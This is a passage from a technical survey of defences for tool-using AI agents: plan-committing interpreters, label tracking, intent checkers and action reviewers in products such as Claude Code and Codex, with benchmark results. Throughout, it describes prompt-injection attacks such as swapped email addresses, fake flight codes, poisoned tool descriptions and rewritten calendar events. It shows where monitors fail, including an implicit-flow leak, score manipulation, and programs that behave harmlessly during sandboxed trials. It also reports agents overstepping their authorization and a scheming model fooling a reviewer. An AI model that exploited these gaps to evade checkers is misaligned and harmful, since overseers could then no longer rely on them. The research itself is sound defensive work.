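| address | lena@attacker.example | The shared file, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| budget | The budget file | The user's private folder | The user and lena@company.example |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that forbids emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it. Under that policy, the interpreter compares lena@attacker.example with the budget's permitted readers, finds no match and blocks the call. Neither model is involved in this decision. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's labels can stop.

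If the attacker had also written "send the payroll file too", the quarantined model might have followed the instruction, but it could only have returned text to store in the address variable, and the program has no line that opens the payroll file.

The policy can still let through a wrong email or block a legitimate one. If the attacker substitutes the address of a colleague who is also allowed to read the budget, the email goes to the wrong person. If Lena has just joined the company and isn't yet on the list, the interpreter blocks an email the user wanted to send.

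### AgentDojo and the cost of CaMeL's policies

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Version 1.2.2 has 97 user tasks and 949 combinations of a task with an attack, according to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026). Each run measures whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's action took place.

Attack rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the wording of the injection. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several wordings on an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V3.1. The same command succeeded 2% of the time on its own and 41% of the time when presented as an urgent message from the user.

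In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack. Some of the attack runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
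| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The committed plan stopped most of the attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also blocked many legitimate tasks. Paying a bill, for example, means taking an account number from a file and using it in a payment, which a strict policy can't distinguish from theft.

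AgentDojo may understate how much the policies help, because most of its attacks try to add an action and relatively few try to replace a value in an action the user requested.

Two of the successful attacks exploited an unusual program. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. Committing to this plan offered little protection, because the file's author could use any of the tools without changing the program.

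Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo with an older model, GPT-4o. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 40% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 79% to 53% and took about nine times as long. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended work, it completed no tasks.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's labels protect a secret only if they follow it everywhere. Garby and colleagues found places where they don't. The program below, adapted from a classic example, reveals whether a bank balance is above $10,000:

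```
high = True
flag = True
if balance > 10000: flag = False
if flag: high = False
if high: send_email("outsider@example.com", "The balance is high")
```

If the balance is $12,000, the third line changes flag, and the interpreter labels flag as private. The condition on the fourth line is then false, so high keeps its original value and public label, and the last line sends the email. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so it misses what the unchanged value of high reveals about the balance. An attacker would have to get the planning model to write such a program, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack.

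Private data can also leak when a program fails and CaMeL has the planning model write a new one. The failure can depend on private data, but the labels don't cover this retry loop. CaMeL censors the error messages, which reduces the leak but doesn't rule it out.

Garby and colleagues wrote a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels don't miss such flows. Their agent, Randori, can also declare in its plan that it will trust a particular value, such as an account number from a bill. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

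The labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled it safely as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

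The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. They ran these tests without policies, so the figures measure only how well the plans resisted attack.

### Keeping data from one request to the next

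An agent that remembers earlier work can read an injection one day and act on it later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planning model reads the saved invoice, the instruction can influence Tuesday's plan.

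The SPA system saves each result in three parts: the value, its labels, and a description such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description, so it can write a step that retrieves the details without itself reading the account number or the hidden instruction.

Each value has a secrecy level *s* and a trust level *t*. In the simple case where the levels form a single scale, a value *y* computed from *x* and *z* has:

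```
s(y) = max(s(x), s(z))
t(y) = min(t(x), t(z))
```

A tool accepts *y* only if *s(y)* is no higher than the tool's secrecy limit and *t(y)* is no lower than the trust it requires. The account number came from an outside document, so its trust level is too low for SPA to use it in a payment. SPA would reject an account number from a genuine Acme invoice for the same reason. The user could still pay by typing the account number into her request, because SPA treats her request as trusted.

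Unlike CaMeL, SPA checks the entire plan before running any of it. Its planning language is deliberately simple, and a variable created inside an "if" can't be used outside it, which rules out the bank balance leak above. If a plan fails the check, SPA ends the request without letting the planning model try again, because an attacker could exploit repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

With GPT-5.4 nano, this strict label check lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 53% to 29%, and it rejected about half of all plans. None of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded with the check on, while four succeeded with it off. All four were on banking task 12, the same task that led CaMeL to write its loop.

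Girrens and Wang also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. The attack success rate was 0.2%, and the agent completed 35% of the tasks. When an earlier step had saved the data a later one needed, the agent retrieved it 90% of the time. These results are weak evidence about delayed attacks, because AgentDojo's injections mainly target the current request. With the label check off, showing the saved values to the planning model raised the attack rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

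### Comparing a value's origin with its authorization

CaMeL and SPA hide outside data from the planning model. AuthGraph, the defence from Wang, Li and Tian, lets the agent read everything and work normally, but compares what it does with a plan that another model wrote from the user's request alone. It builds one graph showing which tools the task needs and where each important value should come from, and a second showing what the agent did.

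In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. A hotel listing contains an injected message telling the agent to use flight code EVIL-123 and visit a web page to verify it. AuthGraph makes three kinds of check:

1. Code blocks any unlisted tool once the agent has finished the planned steps.
2. If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a model decides whether the call helps with the task. It allows a look at the calendar but stops the visit to the web page.
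3. For an expected tool, the checker examines where the values came from. The flight code must appear in the results of the flight search, which offered only FL-456 and FL-789, so EVIL-123 fails.

A rule that merely allowed the booking tool would have accepted EVIL-123, since it looks like any other flight code. But if code can't find an exact match in the third check, a model decides whether the value could still have come from the right source, so a persuasive injection could get through.

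Some tasks, such as "reply to urgent emails", need a plan that depends on what the agent finds. For these, the planning model marks a point where it may read the data and add steps. Code restricts the new steps to a list of tools chosen at the start. An attacker can then influence the plan, but only within that list.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of the tasks, compared with 79% without a defence. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks, AuthGraph completed 51% and let through 2% of the attacks. Removing any one of AuthGraph's three checks raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo to between 12% and 21%. AuthGraph can't detect a false flight code if the attacker has corrupted the flight search, because the code then comes from the expected source.

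### Attacks through tool descriptions and error messages

A planning model that never reads outside data still reads its tools' descriptions, which outsiders may have written. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a benchmark of 959 attacks delivered through tools. In one, a payment tool's description cites an invented regulation that requires the agent to change the recipient. In another, a tool returns a false error message that directs the agent to a malicious backup tool.

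VIGIL uses several models to defend against these attacks. One derives limits from the user's request, and another rewrites tool descriptions to remove commands and false urgency. The agent then proposes possible next steps, and a verifying model checks each against the limits and the request. If it rejects a step, the agent goes back and tries another. The results below are for Qwen3-max:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
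|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 16.0% | 79.6% |
| CaMeL | 25.3% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| VIGIL | 8.1% | 27.5% | 74.5% |

Because CaMeL commits to a plan, the false error messages never led it to call the malicious tool, but it also couldn't look for another way to finish and completed only 2% of those tasks. VIGIL completed 15%, and 3% of the attacks on it succeeded.

VIGIL was weakest against tools that were merely described as better versions of legitimate ones. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time, nearly as often as against CaMeL. VIGIL's performance also depends on the models it uses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it let through 12% of all the tool attacks, and when there was no attack, the agent completed only 41% of tasks, compared with 65% without the defence. When the researchers removed the verifying model from the Qwen version, the attack success rate rose to 45%.

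SPA has another way to keep false tool descriptions away from the planning model, as an optional mode. A model invents descriptions of the tools the request seems to need, and the software matches them to real tools after the plan is complete. The matching failed in about three quarters of the AgentDojo runs, so few tasks reached execution.

### Sending only the unclear cases to a model

SIEVE uses code to check actions that match the plan and a model to check the rest. Before the agent starts, a model writes the plan as a graph of expected tool calls. For each argument, the graph gives an exact value from the request, a field in an earlier result, or an earlier result as a whole. Code can check the first two kinds. For example, if a user asks to transfer $50, the amount must be 50.

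An action that matches passes immediately. If it departs from the graph, or if code can't tell whether it matches, SIEVE calculates a score:

```
score = 0.7n + 0.1r + 0.1p + 0.1(1 - d)
```

Here *n* is a model's estimate of how necessary the action is for the user's task, *r* is how closely the agent's explanation resembles the request, *p* is the reliability of the source, and *d* is the danger of the tool. All four range from 0 to 1. SIEVE approves actions that score 0.8 or more, blocks those that score 0.5 or less, and asks the user about the rest.

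The model's estimate largely determines the score. A money transfer has the highest danger rating, 1, but that lowers the score by only 0.1. If an injection causes the model to rate the transfer as essential (*n* = 1), with *r* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, the score is 0.83 and the system makes the transfer without asking the user.

SIEVE nevertheless did well in tests. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12% to 0.3%, and the agent completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 90% without a defence. Liang and colleagues also used AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out the right action from what it reads. SIEVE let through 5.9% of those attacks, and the agent completed 97.5% of the tasks. IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a graph of tool calls planned in advance, let through 2.8% of the attacks, but the agent completed only 42.5% of the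 tasks.

When the researchers then gave an attacking model SIEVE's scoring rules and had it rewrite each injection once, the attack rate rose to 7.5%. An attacker who kept rewriting would probably do better, as Louck and colleagues did when they repeatedly reworded their attacks on shopping agents.

### What code can guarantee

The five systems differ most in what they do when an action departs from the plan or breaks a rule:

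| System | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Blocks a call that breaks a policy | Code |
| SPA | Ends the request without replanning | Code |
| AuthGraph | Allows some extra steps and limited replanning | Code in clear cases, otherwise a model |
| VIGIL | Rejects the step and tries another | A model |
| SIEVE | Approves, blocks or asks | Code approves matches; a model or the user decides the rest |

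When code decides which actions run, the protection can cover attacks that nobody has tried. If the planning model has read only trusted text and the interpreter runs the program as written, no email or web page read later can add a step. The label checks offer a similar guarantee about values if the labels are complete and the policies are right. Garby and colleagues have proved that the tracking in their language is sound, but CaMeL has no comparable proof.

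A model's decision can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out, even if the model scores perfectly in tests. If 949 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 0.3%, and an attacker who studies the model can look for a different kind. SPA's result of zero successful attacks is more reassuring than the number alone suggests because code enforces the rule behind it.

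Neither approach helps much when the user tells the agent to follow a document and an attacker has rewritten it. SPA can refuse to act on the document, but it would also refuse to act on the genuine version. All 19 attacks that got past SIEVE on AgentLure were of this kind. In one, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. The attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the agent shared it. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not have been able to tell which instruction was genuine. A signature from the colleague who created the event would have let code detect the change.

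## Comparing each action with the recorded request

A committed plan works only if someone can write the steps, or at least a list of permitted tools, before the agent starts gathering information. That is hard for a request like "cancel my stale jobs", because the agent has to inspect the queue to learn which jobs are stale. In such cases, the record can be the request itself. Software stores the user's words where the agent can't change them, and a checker decides before each tool call whether those words authorize the call.

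Agents need such a check even when nobody is attacking them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks and found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of delegated tasks. Harmless pressures in the situation caused more overstepping than injected instructions did.

### Exact fields and approximate meanings

The checker can be ordinary code, a language model or a combination. Code can compare exact values, such as whether the amount is 50 when a user writes "transfer $50 to Alice". If the user writes "delete the stale jobs", code can't work out which jobs are stale. A model can interpret such words, but it can also misread them, and an attacker may be able to get it to approve the wrong action.

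*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early checker that relied on a model. The model lists the user's goals. It then extracts each instruction from the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and scores from 0 to 1 how much the instruction contributes to each goal. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield treats it as misaligned, stops any tool call based on it and reminds the agent what the user wanted. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent completed 70% of its tasks under attack, compared with 50% without the defence.

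Whether an action contributes to a goal is a weak test of whether it is permitted. Deleting a colleague's files would contribute to "free up some disk space", and the zero rule allows any action that contributes even slightly. The judging model also reads tool results, so it sees any text an attacker has put in them.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge permission. They kept the action the same and changed only the evidence. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a delegation is active but not after someone revokes it. Two of the eight checkers they tried, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which looks for unsafe content rather than missing permission, allowed 72.

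Adding a second judge can do more harm than good. On a harder set of 1,215 requests from access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. When Jing and colleagues also required Safeguard's approval, Safeguard blocked the one wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

A checker can also look stricter than it is. When the researchers asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to explain its decisions in a set structure, it failed to return a usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. The software blocked each of those actions, so a count of blocked attacks would have included failures to answer as attacks the model had caught. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved this, but some of the decisions were still wrong.

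### Checking the values in each call

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, have a model interpret the request once and leave the later comparisons to code. Their system, IntentFlow, checks the arguments of a tool call as well as the tool's name. Suppose a user writes "Send the Q3 summary to my manager":

1. A model turns the request into a list of authorized values, including the action (send an email) and the recipient ("my manager").
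2. A directory that people maintain converts "my manager" to manager@company.com.
3. The agent proposes an email to legal-team@company.com, an address it found in the company's own records.
4. Code finds that this address neither matches the list nor appears in the request, and blocks the call.

If a call passes, IntentFlow hashes it and recomputes the hash just before the tool runs, so that nothing can change the call in between.

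A check based only on the address's source would have allowed the email, because the company's records are trusted. The researchers built 50 attacks of this kind. The source-only check let all 50 through, and IntentFlow let through none. A simplified check modelled on CaMeL also stopped all 50, but it refused 16 of 50 legitimate requests. Those users had referred to a person or service by an everyday name, and the check required each value to appear word for word in the request.

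In the main test, 24 of 200 attacks got past IntentFlow, while 101 got past the source-only checker. All 200 matching legitimate tasks went ahead. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, attachments, file paths and similar arguments succeeded. All 24 successful attacks changed content, such as an email's subject line or the text of a file, which IntentFlow leaves unrestricted, much as Progent's rule for Slack does.

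Ameur and colleagues also ran a live gpt-4o-mini agent on 110 tasks with planted values. The agent proposed a corrupted call in 17 tasks, and in 16 of those the attacker had put the instruction in one document and the false value in another. IntentFlow blocked all 17 calls and allowed 48 of 50 legitimate tasks. With so few corrupted calls, the true blocking rate could be as low as about 82%. In the main benchmark, a decision typically took 63.6 milliseconds, and 5% took more than 242 milliseconds, not counting the model's initial reading of the request.

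These figures assume a nearly ideal record. The researchers supplied the correct list of authorized values for each task and, in most tests, told the system which documents an attacker had altered. When they had a model extract the lists for 400 of the tasks, no decision changed, but they caution that those tasks are too easy to show that extraction is accurate. They also labelled by hand which arguments needed strict checking. Software that inferred these labels for other companies' tools missed 26% of the arguments that needed strict checking.

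The directory is another weak point. In a separate test, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests that named online services. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

Some other checkers estimate how strongly outside text influenced a call. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number. The number has to influence the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money.

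The researchers built 24 cases that kept the action the same but moved one necessary value from the user's message to a legitimate tool result. In all 24, the influence score moved towards "attack". On average, it moved further than when they replaced the action with an unauthorized one. In a separate test, Ahad and colleagues found that AgentWatcher, a checker that has a model apply rules to the influential text, lowered the attack success rate from 16% to zero but also lowered the agent's task score from 60% to 28%.

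### Intent Contracts: a planner without tools

IntentFlow interprets the request once, at the start. *Intent Contracts* by Wang and colleagues, whose tests on computer-maintenance requests the first section described, has a model interpret it again at every step. A strong model, the planner, reads all the tool results but has no tools. A smaller model, the executor, has the tools but never sees their results. Each step works as follows:

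1. The planner submits a contract with three main parts. These are a goal of at most 100 words, a word-for-word quotation from the user, and scope fields that name the network hosts the step may contact and the folders it may write to.
2. Code confirms that the user really wrote the quotation, that the scope is no wider than the configured limits, and that the goal doesn't contain a ready-made command.
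3. The executor compares the goal with the user's messages and writes one tool call for the part they support.
4. The planner receives the tool's output. The executor gets only a receipt showing the output's length and whether the command succeeded.

The planner can therefore affect the system only through a short statement that the software logs before anything happens. The researchers call the executor "trusted", meaning they assume that it tries to follow the user, but not that it is always right.

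They compared this with two reviewers that approve or refuse the planner's commands. One receives only the user's words, the commands already run and the proposed command. The other also receives the planner's goal and the verified quotation. The table gives results for the 96 original requests.

| Arrangement | All work done, nothing unauthorized | Runs with an unauthorized change | Median time |
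|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, with tools | 9 | 15 | 25 s |
| Small model alone, with tools | 4 | 1 | 11 s |
| Reviewer without the goal | 10 | 10 | 82 s |
| Reviewer with the goal | 7 | 2 | 96 s |
| Contracts | 12 | 10 | 179 s |

On these requests, contracts were slow and no safer than the simpler reviewer. They did better in the test that added an extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message, completing the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for the reviewer with the goal. When the planner combined permitted and unpermitted work in one command, the reviewer had to refuse the whole command. The user's task then had to wait for a narrower command, which the planner never proposed in 13 runs. With contracts, the executor could write a call for only the permitted part.

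The three failures under contracts had a different cause. The planner quoted the added sentence in every contract it submitted. In a second test, the user asked for four changes and the researchers added a fifth to the planner's copy of the request. The four requested changes were completed in all 24 runs under contracts, and in 19 runs under the reviewer with the goal.

Contracts also leave a readable log. On the original requests, all 56 objects that changed appeared by name in the goal of the contract under which they changed. With the reviewer that had the goal, 16 objects changed and 2 appeared by name in the goal, although the commands named all 16. Contracts therefore let someone investigating a mistake compare the planner's interpretation with the user's words without decoding commands.

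The log doesn't prevent unauthorized changes. After the researchers explained a confusing term in the requests, the contract system made unauthorized changes in 29 of 96 runs, compared with 14 for the planner working alone. This was mostly because the contract system changed something in more runs, 64 compared with 35. The share of those runs with a wrong target was similar for both.

The small model made unauthorized changes more often when it had more responsibility. In one variant, it read the tool results and did the whole task after a single contract, and it made unauthorized changes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 3 of the same 30 for the step-by-step version. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the trusted side check the planner's choice of targets against the system itself, but they have not yet built this check. They also acknowledge that a shell command can write outside the folders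 named in a contract, and that they never tested a planner trying to deceive the executor.

### Checkers in Chrome, Claude Code and Codex

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use a second model to check an agent's actions, but they show it different things:

| Checker | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered web content |
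| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and some facts about the code repository | The agent's own messages and the tool results |
| Codex's Auto-review | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the critic as a Gemini-based model that vets each action after the agent has planned it. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and gives the agent feedback. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may open it.

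Keeping web pages away from the critic stops instructions on those pages from reaching it directly, but it also means the critic can't check the agent's reasons against the page. If a shop falsely says that a cheaper shoe has sold out, the critic would presumably see only a sensible step towards buying shoes. Parker gives no error rates.

Anthropic has published error rates for a two-stage check on Claude Code's actions. In the first stage, the model answers only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking. The second stage uses written reasoning to reconsider whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut wrong blocks from 8.5% of ordinary calls to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% for real overreach, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for simulated attempts to send data out.

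Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company has since strengthened the checker. After attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, Anthropic gave the checker more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers, who tend to approve prompts by habit, stopped 13.6%. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

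Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer. The reviewer checks only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused 7. The agent found a safer approach in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

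In simulations, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injected actions in three categories of attack. When deletion and data tampering are included, the refusal rate for injected actions drops to 90.2%, although the researchers considered many of the missed actions too minor to block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also reports that the reviewer can look up missing context but rarely does.

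Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also don't expect the reviewer to stop a scheming model, since the model could write an innocent-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's checker is better, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on Claude models without it, which left it almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

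### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. File edits were a major reason. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the checking model, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. But if a project file controls a live service, editing it can have the same effect as a command the model would have refused. The argument for intent records requires every consequential action to go through the checker, and some of these edits don't.

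*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured excess authority directly, whereas most tests record only what an agent happened to try. It gave each checker thousands of calls that an AgentDojo task did not need, and weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible payment.

| Checker | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without the checker | Tasks completed with it |
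|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 86% | 74% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 87% | 65% |
| Progent | 10% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30% | 92% | 89% |

Permission Assistant is a model that reads only the user's request and the proposed call. A list that permits the right tools with any arguments would allow 36%, and auto mode allowed nearly as much. But auto mode refused only about 1% to 3% of the calls a task was entitled to make, while Permission Assistant refused 5% of the same calls and Progent 13%.

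The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode. Sharma and colleagues could test it only on calls that its own agent agreed to propose, and Anthropic designed it to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one.

### Showing the checker the agent's reasons

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't sway it. In a test where the checker could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse at catching overreach. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show how much harm the explanations did by themselves. The checker missed the least overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

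The argument for showing the checker an agent's reasons is that it can compare them with the action. If the agent says it is restarting a test server and the command restarts the live one, the mismatch is a warning. This fits the first test by Wang and colleagues, in which the reviewer that saw the planner's goal allowed fewer unauthorized changes. They also cite a study by Sreevatsa and others, in which a model's comments on its own code helped a monitor even when the model was trying to hide something from the monitor.

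The benefit shrank once the confusing term in the requests was explained. The reviewer that saw the reasons then allowed unauthorized changes in 18 of 96 runs, and the other reviewer did so in 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer that saw the reasons also refused more often and safely completed 19 tasks, compared with 32 for the other. The reasons seem to have made it more cautious without making it much better at telling authorized changes from unauthorized ones.

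Hiding everything the agent has read also has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, Claude Code's checker can't determine whether the agent found that ID in the queue or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback because attackers' text comes in through tool results.

One compromise is to show the checker only claims that code has verified, such as the quotations in a contract. A real quotation can still be irrelevant to the action, so the checker must treat it as evidence, not permission. On the current evidence, hiding free-form explanations from the checker seems safer when an agent reads untrusted text, because the explanations have uncertain benefit and an attacker could write them.

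### Showing the checker what a command does

Facts about an action may be more useful than the agent's account of it. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which could include the source code. A checker that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. Software records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's task. The software keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

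Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin was always a false refusal.

| What the checker saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
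| Full conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, more context mainly made the checker more likely to flag any action. With the observed effects, the checker did slightly better when it wasn't given the conversation, though the difference is only about seven tasks. The conversation would matter more in real work, where a user sometimes does want a file deleted.

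Wu and colleagues designed tasks that hide the harm from anyone reading the command. When they replaced auto mode's built-in checker in Claude Code with Caper, the share of these tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both checkers ran on an OpenAI model, not the one Anthropic uses. On a more varied set of tasks, the share fell less, from 14.8% to 10%.

Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back an email or a payment, so it blocks the connection and reports the attempt. A malicious program could also detect the trial, do nothing harmful during it, and delete the files the next time it runs.

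## Open-ended tasks: when the record must change during the work

A recorded request is a useful standard only if it settles which actions the user would accept. In a long investigation it often can't, because the user doesn't yet know what the agent will find.

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent, "Find out why our website is slow and fix it." The agent has access to the server's logs, the site's code, the customer database and the shop's account with its hosting company. It finds that product pages take six seconds to load. Most of the delay comes from a database search for customer reviews, which is slow because, without an index, the database has to read every row to find the right ones. A smaller delay comes from a chat window that the marketing team added last month. The agent could add the index, remove the chat window, rent a larger server, or do all three.

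### Writing the website's record in advance

The owner could start with a list of permitted actions. She allows reading logs and editing code because both seem relevant to a slow site. The best fix is to add a database index, but the checker blocks it because it isn't on the list. If she also allows changes to the database's structure, the agent may be able to delete a table. She could allow only new indexes, but if she already knew the site needed one, she would have little need for the agent to investigate.

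A committed plan might say "measure the pages, find the slowest part, fix it". The third step is a blank for an action that isn't known yet. CaMeL's programs can leave a blank for a value such as an email address, but not for a step. The owner could instead write a branch for each possible cause. Ten causes need ten branches if the fixes don't affect each other and up to 2^10 = 1,024 if they do, and the plan still fails if the real cause isn't one of the ten.

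A budget of $100 and 20 changes would stop the agent from renting an enormous server, but not from taking the shop offline with a single free change. A required result, such as product pages that load within two seconds, is easy to measure, but the agent could achieve it by removing all the photographs.

### How false refusals add up

The owner could choose narrow limits and accept some false refusals. On a short errand that may be tolerable. But suppose the website job needs 200 actions and the checker wrongly blocks 2% of them, independently of each other:

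```
expected wrong blocks      = 200 × 0.02 = 4
chance of no wrong blocks  = 0.98^200   ≈ 0.018
```

She can expect about four interruptions, and only about 1.8% of such jobs would finish without one. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on ordinary calls, about 45% would. For 90% to finish uninterrupted, the checker could make only about one mistake in 1,900 actions.

In practice, mistaken blocks are not independent, because a badly drawn rule blocks the same kind of command every time. More jobs therefore finish without interruption than if the mistakes were independent, but jobs that need the blocked command get stuck. Claude Code tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try another approach, then turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each action had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would happen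 in fewer than one job in 600. But if the job needs the forbidden action, three attempts in a row may fail within a minute.

Few checkers help the agent find another way to reach its goal. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the enforcement systems it covers respond to a forbidden action by blocking it, logging it and continuing, or aborting the task. One system, Agent-C, can replace a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. None can plan a new series of steps that obeys the rules and still reaches the goal.

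### The argument that full specification is impossible

In their May 2026 paper, Wang, Li and Tian argue that a better record can't solve this. An agent has too many possible actions to list, and whether one is acceptable depends on its context. The agent also has to replan as new subgoals appear and the outside world changes. A user therefore can't state every permission before the task begins. Fixed rules also can't make judgments that depend on meaning. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the .tmp files in a folder depends on how the user works. The researchers conclude that people have to keep taking part in security decisions.

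The premise about the number of possible actions is the weakest, because a single sentence such as "Read anything on the test server and change nothing on the live one" can cover an unlimited number of them. The premise about new subgoals is much stronger. The shop's owner may have no opinion about removing the chat window until she learns that the window delays every page by half a second. In that case, part of *W*, the set of actions the user would accept, doesn't exist yet when she writes the record, so no wording can capture it.

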